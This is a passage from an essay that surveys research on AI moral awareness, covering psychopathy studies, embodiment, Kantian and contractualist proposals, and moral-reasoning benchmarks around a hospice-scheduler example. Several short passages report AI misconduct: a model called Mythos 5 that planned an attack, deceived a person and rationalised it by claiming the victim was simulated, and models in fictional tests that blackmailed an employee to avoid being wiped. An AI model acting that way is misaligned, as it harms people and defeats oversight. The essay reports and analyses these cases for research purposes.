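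Across six further studies that used the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, people with stronger psychopathic traits gave less weight to every foundation except loyalty, where the difference wasn't significant. The correlation was strongest for care, at −0.26, though not significantly stronger than the others. This fits sentimentalism better, but a person can give care less weight and still know that cruelty is wrong. People can also know what society condemns without agreeing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some participants for their own view and others for society's. The study's results suggest that psychopathy involves both a different understanding of society's rules and different personal standards.

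### Automatic reactions to wrongdoing

Sentimentalists can reply that an intelligent person can learn the right answers without meaning them. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* makes the related point that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and that reasoning about words can't produce a moral response without the appropriate emotions.

Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit moral evaluations*, therefore tried to measure reactions that people can't control. Participants saw two words in quick succession, such as "murder" and "baking". In the first experiment they had between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds to judge whether the second word named something morally wrong, while ignoring the first. Someone who reacts strongly to "murder" will sometimes call baking wrong. The team's model gives the chance of a correct answer in such a case:

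chance of being correct = I + (1 − I) × (1 − U) × (1 − B)

Here I is the chance that the person judges the second word as intended. If that fails, U is the chance that the reaction to the first word decides the answer. If neither happens, the person guesses, and B is the chance of guessing "wrong". With made-up values of 0.6 for I and 0.5 for B, a person with a strong reaction to murder (U = 0.3) is correct 74% of the time, and one with a weak reaction (U = 0.1) is correct 78% of the time.

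Across four experiments, people with more psychopathic tendencies had weaker automatic reactions to moral wrongs, but not to unpleasant things that weren't immoral. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the study, reports similar results from prisoners in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, as though they were quoting other people.

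This is the sentimentalists' best evidence, but its strength depends on what "appreciate" means. If it means having the automatic reaction, psychopaths fail to appreciate moral rules by definition. If it means grasping why murder is wrong, a weak reaction to a word is only indirect evidence. We would also learn little from the test about whether a machine feels anything. BERT's very low score for "killing" came from how people use the word, so it is not evidence that BERT feels horror.

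Overall, the research doesn't support the strong form of the first premise, since people with weak moral emotions mostly make ordinary moral judgements. They are also more likely to behave immorally, and Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) say others have called this combination a puzzling dissociation. Feeling may matter more for acting on a moral judgement than for making one. This should interest the hospice, because Mythos 5 also gave good answers about harm and then attacked anyway. The comparison is limited, though, because psychopathic offenders still have some emotion, and training might give a machine the motivation that people get from feeling.

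Research on younger offenders could help test the first premise. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes work in which juvenile offenders showed a wider range of unusual moral reasoning than adults with psychopathic traits do. The adults may have learned to reason better, or only to make a better impression. If they had learned to judge well while their emotions stayed weak, the premise would be very hard to defend.

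The second premise is harder to test. Researchers could look inside a model for states that work as emotions do, such as one that makes a report of suffering hard to set aside during another task. They could then suppress those states and see whether the model's behaviour changed. But a change wouldn't show that the model felt anything. Its behaviour couldn't show that either, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has them.

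### Whether intelligence needs a body

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic about machines. He is replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, such as counting grains of sand. Cruz's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine with general intelligence like ours has to have a body.
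2. Anything with a body in our world has to deal with limited resources, cooperate with others, and live among tools and customs that others have made.
3. Human morality grew out of these conditions.
4. So such a machine will share our moral foundations, and its values will vary no more than people's do.

Cruz bases the first premise on embodied cognition, research that treats thinking as something the brain does together with the body and its surroundings. For example, the nerve cells that control a leech's swimming fire too slowly for it to swim unless they get feedback from the water. He admits that some well-known experiments in this field have failed to replicate.

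Cruz uses "moral foundations" to mean the conditions in the second premise, not values such as care and loyalty. He concedes that those values might not carry over to machines, since engineers don't need to build ones that start out as helpless as children, but he thinks his own foundations are more basic.

The first premise looks weaker now than it did in 2019. Mythos 5 has no body, but it planned an attack over many steps and changed its approach when permitted methods failed. Cruz could reply that a computer network is also an environment, and he accepts that perceiving a virtual world as if one had a body would count as embodiment. But if working in a network is enough, Mythos 5 was in much the situation he describes. It worked among tools that people had made, and it had to deal with one of those people, whom it tried to deceive.

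This is a problem for the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Scarcity forces agents to take each other into account, but Cruz himself lists conflict and deception as possible results, as well as sharing. A machine that could do without human help would have less reason to share. Even if its values fell within the human range, they could still be those of a tyrant.

Cruz also says that a machine with very alien goals wouldn't seem intelligent to us. That may be true, but such a machine could still do a great deal of harm.

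Researchers could test much of this by training similar agents with and without bodies, having them share scarce resources, and seeing whether they treat weaker parties fairly. If the agents without bodies did just as well, Cruz could still say that they weren't fully intelligent, because no experiment could settle how to use the word "intelligent".

*Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* makes the narrower claim that machines need to interact with the world through a body to acquire the concepts behind moral sensitivity. The evidence from models trained on text is mixed. Llama, which has no body, developed separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. But several models did worse than members of the public at picking out what mattered in cases like Ethan's cat inspection. The claim would gain support if a model with a body did better on such cases than an otherwise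 similar model without one.

### Whether caring needs something to lose

People with psychopathy have bodies, so a body isn't enough to make someone care about others. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) puts the emphasis on vulnerability:

1. Things matter to an agent only if its own survival depends on what happens.
2. A vulnerable agent can't control everything, so it does better in the long run if its partners survive and can act effectively too.
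3. It will therefore come to include those partners in its sense of itself, and look after them.

Under this approach, a machine would have to keep itself running and would try to maximise its "empowerment", roughly how much influence it has over its own future. If it depended on others, it would also have a reason to increase their empowerment. Its concern for them would then come from its own situation, whereas an ordinary assistant's comes from values its designers imposed.

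The hospice is a hard case for this proposal, which bases the reason to include others on how well they coordinate with the agent, how reliable they are, and whether they and the agent have a future together. A dying man has little to offer on any of these counts, so an agent that cared only about useful partners would look after the nurses and leave him in pain.

A defender could point out that human compassion started with people's own children and now extends to baby seals. A machine's concern might spread in the same way, but someone would have to show that it does. A machine with something to lose would also have a reason to protect itself. Some models in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas blackmailed an employee who was about to wipe them, and designing a system to value its own survival could make such behaviour more likely.

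The first premise is doubtful too. A nurse can want a patient's pain to stop even though her own survival doesn't depend on it. Humans may be able to care only because their ancestors had to survive, but a machine might acquire that ability some other way.

An experiment could compare agents that have to maintain themselves with agents that don't, and measure which group more often helps a stranger who can never repay them. This would show whether that vulnerability leads to more help, but not whether the agent cared about the stranger for the stranger's own sake, because a trained habit of helping could look the same.

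### Responding to reasons

Functional accounts do not require feelings, a body or needs. Swoboda and Lauwaert hold that values rank options and guide choices, so a system with something that plays this role can have values, whatever it is made of. They leave open whether AI systems can have beliefs, which fits awkwardly with their definition of a value as a state of affairs that someone believes to be good.

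Sinnott-Armstrong describes a related account of when people are answerable for what they do. It divides responding to reasons into two abilities. An agent is receptive if it can recognise that something counts for or against an action, and reactive if it can adjust its behaviour to fit. The scheduler is receptive if it treats the man's pain as a reason to send help, and reactive if it then changes the rota.

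These abilities are testable, and Mythos 5 was stronger in some than in others. It could recognise the harm in its attack when asked, but it didn't act on that recognition. On a functional account, this is a serious failing whether or not the model has feelings, and giving it feelings would help only if they changed its behaviour.

Critics can object that this makes moral awareness too easy to attain, since even a triage formula ranks patients by their pain. A functionalist can respond that the system should also recognise suffering described in unfamiliar words, weigh it against other considerations, and identify reasonable exceptions, none of which the formula can do. A critic might still say that nothing matters to such a system. Functionalists and sentimentalists could agree on everything the system would do and still disagree about whether anything matters to it, so more behavioural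 tests wouldn't resolve the dispute.

### Following Kant without being a moral agent

Immanuel Kant based morality on reason rather than feeling, but his requirements are no easier for a machine to meet. In his view, a moral agent has free will and acts out of respect for a moral law that its own reason gives it. The philosopher Oluwaseun Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that AI systems can't meet these requirements, because their behaviour comes from programming and patterns in data, but argues that they can still follow Kant's principles.

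Sanwoolu's proposal uses Kant's formula of universal law, which tells people to act only on a maxim that they could will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will break a promise whenever it suits me". She chose this formula because Kant's other formulas depend more on free will and rationality. A system could apply it without being a moral agent, much as a child can tell the truth because a parent insists on it. Other philosophers have argued that duties can't apply to something that isn't a moral agent. Sanwoolu answers that we can constrain a system morally without holding it morally accountable.

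The difficulty is finding the right maxim. Suppose somebody has promised Toby $5,000 under duress. "I ought always to keep promises" leaves out the duress, and a person with good judgement would revise the maxim to include it. Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have something that works like this judgement because they interpret each word in context. For example, they can tell "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". But recognising that duress can release someone from a promise requires much more than this.

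She also tried the idea out on Google's Gemini, asking it to judge as a Kantian whether Harry acted permissibly when he baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer gave him the maxim of using the oven even though it wastes energy, which failed the test. When she asked for other possible maxims, it gave three:

- Using whatever appliances are available, which probably fails.
- Using this oven because he can't afford a better one, which might pass or fail.
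- Using it just this once while working towards something more sustainable, which is more likely to pass.

Sanwoolu sees this as a simulation of sensitivity to context. She acknowledges that Gemini's argument relied on the consequences of everyone doing the same, whereas Kant's test is whether a person could will the maxim without contradiction.

The trial also shows a weakness in the proposal, because the verdict on Harry's single action depended on how Gemini described it. A scheduler could describe leaving the man until morning as "following a protocol that protects other patients" or as "leaving people in agony when the manager doesn't answer". If it chooses the description after the action, it can make almost anything pass the test. Mythos 5 did something similar when it produced one invalid argument after another that its victim was simulated.

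Sanwoolu suggests training systems by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. But the same behaviour can come from different maxims. One grocer may charge fair prices because it is honest and another because it keeps customers, and a system that observed only their behaviour at the till couldn't distinguish the two motives.

Researchers could check whether a trained system settles on descriptions that include the morally relevant facts, even when those facts are inconvenient for its task, but not whether it acted out of respect for the moral law. Kant doubted that people could be certain of this motive even in themselves.

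### Understanding why an act is right

In the University of Kansas article *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025), Sanwoolu says the advantage of an ethical framework is that it gives a system reasons ("Do this because") and not just instructions ("Do this"). But someone can accept a reason without understanding it.

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes moral understanding from correct moral belief. In one of her examples, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend whether eating meat is wrong. The friend says it is, and Eleanor accepts this without thinking further. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. A person who understands why can explain the reason in her own words and use it to reach the right conclusion in a similar case.

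The hospice can test for these abilities. A scheduler that understands why the man needs help should also respond to a patient who is struggling to breathe but isn't in pain. It should also understand why the case changes if a nurse is already at the bedside. Language models are good at giving explanations, but Libert and colleagues found that rewording a case could reverse what some of them did. Someone who had grasped the reason would be less easily swayed by the wording.

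Hills also thinks that a right act has full moral worth only if the agent understands why it is right and does it for those reasons. If a scheduler sends the nurse because the message contains the word "complaint", the man is just as grateful, but the act lacks full moral worth by this standard.

Huckleberry Finn is a problem for this view. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though he couldn't explain why that makes his action right. Sinnott-Armstrong's psychopaths are the opposite case, because they can state the rule but aren't moved by it. If Arpaly is right, a system could pass every test of whether it can explain what makes an action right and still deserve less credit than Huck.

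Experiments that change one fact at a time can show what a system is responding to, but Hills and Arpaly could agree on all the results and still disagree about how much credit that response deserves.

### Awareness, responsibility and being wronged

Whether a machine can be morally aware is a different question from whether it would make sense to punish it, so showing that punishment would make no sense doesn't show that the machine can't be morally aware. People often confuse both questions with a third, which is whether the machine has interests that others ought to respect. Familiar cases give different combinations of answers to the three questions.

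| Case | Is it morally aware? | Does it deserve blame? | Can others wrong it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A young child | Partly | Not fully | Yes |
| A sniffer dog | Barely, if at all | No | Yes |
| An adult with severe psychopathy | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| A reliable hospice scheduler | On a functional account, perhaps | Probably not | Unknown |

Sanwoolu gives the example of a sniffer dog that misses a shipment of drugs. The consequences may be serious, but nobody thinks the dog has behaved immorally. She says the same of banking software that overpays a customer. Either can still perform badly, and people can retrain or replace it.

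In discussing psychopathy, Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. Attributability is whether an action expresses someone's character, and accountability is whether the person is a fit target for blame and punishment. He thinks psychopaths' crimes do express their character, but that psychopaths aren't accountable if they can't appreciate moral wrongs. He would have courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them securely for treatment. Levy argues that full blame would be inappropriate even if psychopaths do understand what morality requires. On his view, a system could understand morality and still not be a proper target for blame.

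If the scheduler kept leaving patients in pain, the pattern would be attributable to it, meaning that the pattern would show how the system tends to behave. That would be a good reason to stop using it. Holding the scheduler accountable is harder to justify, because resentment and punishment seem pointless against something that may be incapable of remorse. The hospice and the developer would still have to answer to the patients, and calling the scheduler a moral agent shouldn't excuse them. Tests of what a system notices and does are relevant here, but they can't establish whom a society should hold accountable.

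Whether others can wrong the scheduler depends on a further set of facts. Freire and colleagues cite research in which people judge other minds along two dimensions, agency, which includes planning and moral action, and experience, which includes pleasure and pain. They point out that agency doesn't imply that a system has any welfare to protect. A scheduler might be a moral agent and yet feel nothing, whereas a dog can suffer without being much of a moral agent. Comparing the scheduler's internal organisation with that of animals that feel pain could provide some evidence of whether it can suffer, but researchers would need a theory of which similarities matter. If the scheduler wrote "please don't switch me off", it might only be repeating a line from fiction.

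Making machines vulnerable so that they will care would also make it more plausible that others can harm them. If the proposal worked, the hospice might have a scheduler that cared about the man in pain, but the hospice would also have to consider whether it was fair to run that scheduler all night, every night, and wipe it when a better version came out. A scheduler that responds to reasons but has no needs of its own would probably raise fewer of these worries, and it could still get a nurse to him.

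## Research programmes and what each would have to show

Researchers disagree about where to begin building a scheduler that responds reliably to reasons. Some want better data and tests first. Others want to start by copying whatever leads children to help, human brains to reward kindness or neighbours to reach agreements.

### Better moral data

Zangari and colleagues hope their survey will prepare the way for "morally aware AI systems". They assume that models learn about morality from data, so they want reliable datasets that cover more languages and cultures. They also want ontologies that set out how moral concepts relate, and explanations of why a model gave a text a particular label.

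The case for adding more languages is stronger than its proponents suggest. They describe the 2011 questionnaire study by Graham, Haidt and colleagues as robust evidence that moral foundations theory applies across cultures, but most of its respondents lived in the United States. A useful first experiment would be to add labels from Hindi speakers, for example, and test whether a model can then identify why a haircut might upset a Brahmin family.

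Better data would mainly help a system detect moral concerns. If an explanation shows that the word "agony" triggered a care label, the hospice learns why the scheduler flagged a message, but not why it then did not change the rota.

### Changing one detail at a time

Haas and colleagues prefer to begin with tests. Their co-author Joshua May told UAB Reporter that talk about models' "moral expertise" assumes an ability that nobody can yet test for. The group identifies three obstacles to testing: models can imitate moral reasoning, any case involves many considerations, and morality varies between cultures and areas of life.

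Imitation is a problem because models' training data includes most of the published test questions and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases in which the familiar answer may be wrong. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. It resembles incest, but no relatives have sex, so a model that condemns it as incest may only be reacting to the resemblance.

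A hospice could write a case like this too. Suppose the man is in severe pain but has refused anything that would make him drowsy before his son's flight lands at six. The message has the usual signs that he needs a nurse with a sedating painkiller, so a scheduler that only matches signs will send one. A scheduler that responds to reasons would take his refusal into account, perhaps by asking a nurse to phone him about pain relief that would leave him alert.

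To deal with the many considerations in a case, Haas and colleagues propose questions with replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not. Suppose the scheduler gets help to the man in 90 of 100 runs of the original case. The tester then changes one detail at a time:

- The message arrives on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The result should stay near 90, give or take about 8 for chance.
- The daughter leaves a voicemail with the same facts. Again, the result should barely change.
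- The man's next visit is in twenty minutes instead of ten hours. The scheduler should usually leave the rota alone.
- The nurse ten minutes away is sitting with another dying patient. The scheduler should still look for help, but from somebody else.

A scheduler that always sent the nurse would pass the first two checks and fail the last two, so a tester needs both kinds of change.

Somebody has to decide which details are irrelevant, and that depends on the case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for changing exactly one trivial detail of a dilemma, and its examples include the weather and the time of day. In the hospice case, the time of day matters a great deal, because if the daughter wrote at half past six in the morning, her father would wait half an hour instead of ten hours.

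Culture also affects what is relevant. Moving the message from Thursday to Saturday would normally make no difference, but an Orthodox Jewish family that doesn't use the phone on the Sabbath would probably break that rule only for something grave. May and his co-authors suggest that the world may need a global initiative to develop culture-specific tests. Freire and colleagues describe the pluralism problem differently, as models' tendency to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A model that adapted to every culture would do well by May's account of the problem but might do badly by Freire's.

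Early results from tests of this kind are mixed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant material from a set of 60 texts and images to moral questions. The additions shifted models' judgements by 30% or more in some cases, and unpleasant material was particularly likely to make models behave immorally. In MORPH-1K, irrelevant additions barely changed the content of the moral features that models listed. Both results could be right, since a model might list the same features but weigh them differently after reading something unpleasant.

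### What 69 papers tested

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025, a period in which the number of such papers doubled about every 14 months. They counted what the researchers had tested:

| Feature of the evaluation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test cases | 66 | 96% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
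| Request for a justification | 33 | 48% |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Whether users can steer the model towards another moral outlook | 13 | 19% |
| Whether the model knows that it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

None of the papers checked whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict.

Snoswell and colleagues recommend three changes. Researchers should replace tidy scenarios with the unfiltered information that a working agent receives. They should pay less attention to a model's verdicts and more to how well it reasons and whether users can steer it within reasonable limits. They should also judge whether the model is consistent and reasonable, instead of comparing its answers with a supposedly correct one.

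By "reasonable" they mean that an agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This standard suits the hospice case, where sensible people might disagree about whether to send the nurse or call a doctor but wouldn't accept ten hours of inaction. Somebody still has to set the acceptable range, so some of the dispute about correct answers remains.

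They also think that better tests could improve models' behaviour. They believe models already understand far more about morality than their behaviour shows, and that judging moral reasoning is easier than producing it. Developers could therefore train a program to recognise good reasoning, then use it to reward models for it. The program would also have to check what the agent did. Otherwise, a model could be rewarded for a well-argued betrayal, as a player could in the prisoner's dilemma experiment.

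### Helping when it costs more

Laura Weidinger, Madeline Reinecke and Julia Haas set out a programme based on child development in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2022). They suggest dividing moral cognition into specific abilities, such as helping without a reward, and testing each through behaviour, as psychologists do with infants. *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, a forerunner of this work, describes a simulated world in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing.

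In an early study, *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) drew on experiments in which toddlers put down a fun toy to fetch something for an adult. They argue that help given for a moral reason should continue as the helper has to give up more to provide it.

In their simulation, a tall agent can pick and eat any fruit. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The tall agent can't see colours, so the short one has to show which fruit it needs by trying to pick it. The tall agent can then pick the fruit and drop it. The team put a desert between the yellow and red fruit and made it wider, so that the tall agent had to go longer without eating in order to help.

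The team trained three tall agents with different amounts of concern for inequality:

reward = own reward − β × (own recent reward − partner's recent reward)

The penalty applies only when the tall agent is ahead. If its recent reward is 10 and its partner's is 4, a β of 0.75 takes away 4.5 points and a β of 0.25 takes away 1.5. As the desert grew, the agent with a β of 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5. The agent with 0.25 stopped helping once doing so reduced its own reward.

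Mao and colleagues decline to conclude that any of the agents behaved more morally. An agent might keep crossing the desert because it is inflexible, so they need to know whether it gives up a morally neutral task when continuing requires a greater sacrifice. They did not run this comparison, and they doubt that their agents would act differently without the short agent there. The penalty also shrinks if the tall agent eats less, which would reduce inequality without helping anyone.

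The method would still transfer well to the hospice. A tester could require the scheduler to make two calls, then five, then ten, to get help for the man. The tester would do the same when a family wants a routine visit moved to fit a hairdresser's appointment. The scheduler should give up much sooner on the family's request.

### Values and instincts in the brain

In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2018), Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron propose a systematic effort to identify and replicate the main findings in neuropsychology that bear on human values, before anyone designs an AI system around them.

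Research on psychopathy shows why replicating studies of moral judgement might be worthwhile. Published studies found a much stronger link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement than unpublished ones did. But replication can only establish which findings about people are reliable. Somebody would still have to decide which human values a machine should have and find a way to build them in.

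Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a more specific plan. He wants to work out how human social instincts operate and give machines something similar. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part with innate circuits, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which issues rewards. A person's concept of "my friend is in pain" develops in the part that learns. The concept's location and form aren't fixed in advance, so it is hard to see how evolution could have built innate circuits that attach a feeling to it.

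Byrnes has explored the possibility that thinking about a friend's pain produces a brief, faint version of the same feeling, which the innate circuits can detect. If something like this is right, engineers could build an equivalent into the reward of a machine that learns as people do, then test in a simulated world whether the machine helps strangers in situations it hasn't met before. But people who find suffering distressing sometimes avoid the sufferer, and the machine might learn to do the same.

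Byrnes's plan is meant for future systems that learn much as a brain does, driven by built-in rewards. It may matter less for language models, which learn their concept of pain from text before any reward shapes their behaviour. Human instincts also include spite and a desire for status, so engineers would have to separate the instincts they want from the rest.

### Simulating an agreement

Contractualists derive moral rules from the agreements people would make, so a machine wouldn't need human instincts to follow those rules. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system should approximate what everyone affected would agree to, and put more effort into this when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

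In one version of the idea, the best arrangement is the one with the largest product of everyone's gains, with each person's gain measured against what they would have without an agreement. Suppose only the man in pain and the duty manager are involved, and the numbers are made up. If the scheduler waits for the duty manager, the man gains 1 and the duty manager gains 5, for a product of 5. If it rings the deputy manager, the man gains 6 and the duty manager gains 4, for a product of 24. Multiplying counts against arrangements in which anyone gains almost nothing.

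The system subtracts the effort each method takes from the product it yields. Suppose following the protocol takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a negotiation takes 5. In the man's case, the protocol scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the negotiation scores 24 − 5 = 19. For a message about parking, where both methods lead to the same answer with a product of 6, the protocol scores 5 and the negotiation scores 1.

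The team tested this on 240 cases an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In half of them, the agent could benefit everyone only by breaking a common rule. The team prompted four models to answer directly, to apply rules, to simulate a bargain, or to choose between rules and bargaining.

All the approaches did almost perfectly on the easy cases. Applying rules took little effort, which the team measured by the amount of text produced, but was often wrong on the hard cases. Simulated bargaining was nearly always right but took the most effort. Letting the model choose gave results in between, and seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

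These results show that models can follow the method, but are weaker evidence that the method finds the right answer. The team wrote both the cases and the answer key, and it based the key on mutual benefit, which it also told the models to maximise in the bargaining prompt. A tougher test would be to ask the people affected whether they accept the result. The hospice scheduler could also fail at an earlier step. If it mistakes the daughter's message for a routine request, it will choose the method that takes less computation and never simulate anything.

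A bargainer, like a machine that cares only about useful partners, may neglect people who have little to offer. Levine and colleagues describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties join because each gains. They acknowledge other versions, including Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) develops Scanlon's version by modelling the bargain as an exchange of competing reasons, each of which must come from an individual's standpoint. The man's objection to ten hours of agony would then count for a lot, whatever he could offer in return.

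Models don't usually reason like this unless asked. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with an instruction to use only contractarianism, the theory that morality is a bargain between self-interested people. Another model scored 94% of the responses as compliant, but only 81% of the individual steps. Without the instruction, the models relied on other theories. A contractualist scheduler would therefore probably need training as well as a prompt.

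### Combining methods

Some researchers doubt that any single approach is enough. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, argue that written rules alone will probably fail because people around the world may never agree on them. They propose a layered system instead. Developers choose people of good character as moral exemplars, and the system learns by inferring the goals behind their behaviour. A set of duties then filters out unacceptable actions, and a check on consequences selects among the rest. When a conflict arises that people would normally settle as a group, the system notifies a board of human overseers.

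For the hospice, this could mean that the system learns from the best coordinators, which is sensible if the hospice can identify them. The order of the layers would matter, because a system that applied a strict duty to follow protocol first would rule out sending the nurse and only then consider the man's pain. A board that meets in office hours could not help with a decision at nine in the evening.

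Seeamber and Badea also discuss keeping a system unsure whether it is in a simulation, so that it behaves as if somebody were watching. This looks risky after Claude Mythos 5's attack, since a system can also use doubt about what is real to excuse bad behaviour.

*Computational ethics* (2022) proposes another combination, a computer version of reflective equilibrium, in which philosophers adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. *Limitations of Computational Morality* calls this misguided without a clear account of moral competence and the concepts behind it. This is a fair warning, but researchers can start with a working definition and refine it as they test it, much as Haas and colleagues propose.

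### Signs of success and failure

Several of these programmes don't specify an experiment or say what would count against them, so some entries in the table are suggestions.

| Programme | Starting assumption | First experiment | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral data | Models learn morality from text and labels | Add labels from a new language community | The model notices concerns it used to miss | Scores rise only on text like the training data |
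| Competence tests | Good answers may be imitation | Change one detail in an unfamiliar case | Choices follow relevant changes only | Trivial details sway choices, or important ones don't |
| Reasonable agents | Many moral questions have no single right answer | Give a model an agent's unfiltered inbox | It finds the problem unprompted | It reasons well only about problems someone points out |
| Child development | Moral motives survive rising costs | Make helping and a neutral task harder | Only the helping continues | Both continue, or both stop |
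| Neuropsychology | Designers need reliable facts about human values | Repeat key studies with large samples | Findings hold up and improve a design | Findings fail, or make no difference to designs |
| Social instincts | Innate rewards make people care | Give a simulated learner a candidate reward | It helps strangers in new situations | It avoids sufferers |
| Contractualism | Right actions are ones people would agree to | Compare simulated bargains with real ones | The people affected accept the result | Simulated parties accept what real people reject |
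| Layered design | No single theory is enough | Add one layer at a time | Each layer prevents mistakes the others miss | The system copies its exemplars' faults |

### Results and conflicts by late 2026

Researchers who build datasets and tests have produced by far the most results. The contractualists have experiments on human judgement and on prompted models, and the developmental programme has its three fruit-picking agents. The neuropsychological and social-instinct programmes still consist mainly of plans and hypotheses about the brain. Seeamber and Badea have proposed a design but not tested it.

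Results conflict even among researchers who test models. MoReBench, which uses expert marking criteria, suggested that models reason poorly. Zhu and Lazar attribute that result to the marking. They had GPT-5.4 look for criteria that were too specific, and it rewrote 44% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were probably too narrow. But after the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test may now be too easy to separate a strong reasoner from a weak one. Two of the models tested had helped with the rewrite. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model might do well on the test and still miss what matters in a messier setting, and that their results don't settle whether its judgements rest on the right sort of reasons. Lazar also co-wrote the survey of 69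 papers. The two positions are compatible if models can analyse a dilemma well but seldom have to find one for themselves.

Researchers disagree more deeply about correct answers. Moral datasets usually record one answer where labellers disagree, but Snoswell and colleagues think that combining people's judgements can produce an inconsistent or unreasonable standard. The two approaches are compatible if labels only help a system notice possible concerns, as when the scheduler flags a message for a closer look, but they conflict once a majority's label decides what the scheduler does.

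The developmental and contractualist programmes also treat the burden on the agent differently. Mao and colleagues look for an agent that keeps helping even when it has to give up more to do so, while Levine and colleagues want one that saves effort. In principle, an agent could save effort on thinking and still be generous with help. But in a busy hospice, thinking and helping draw on the same limited time, and somebody has to decide how many calls the scheduler should make for one patient while other messages wait.
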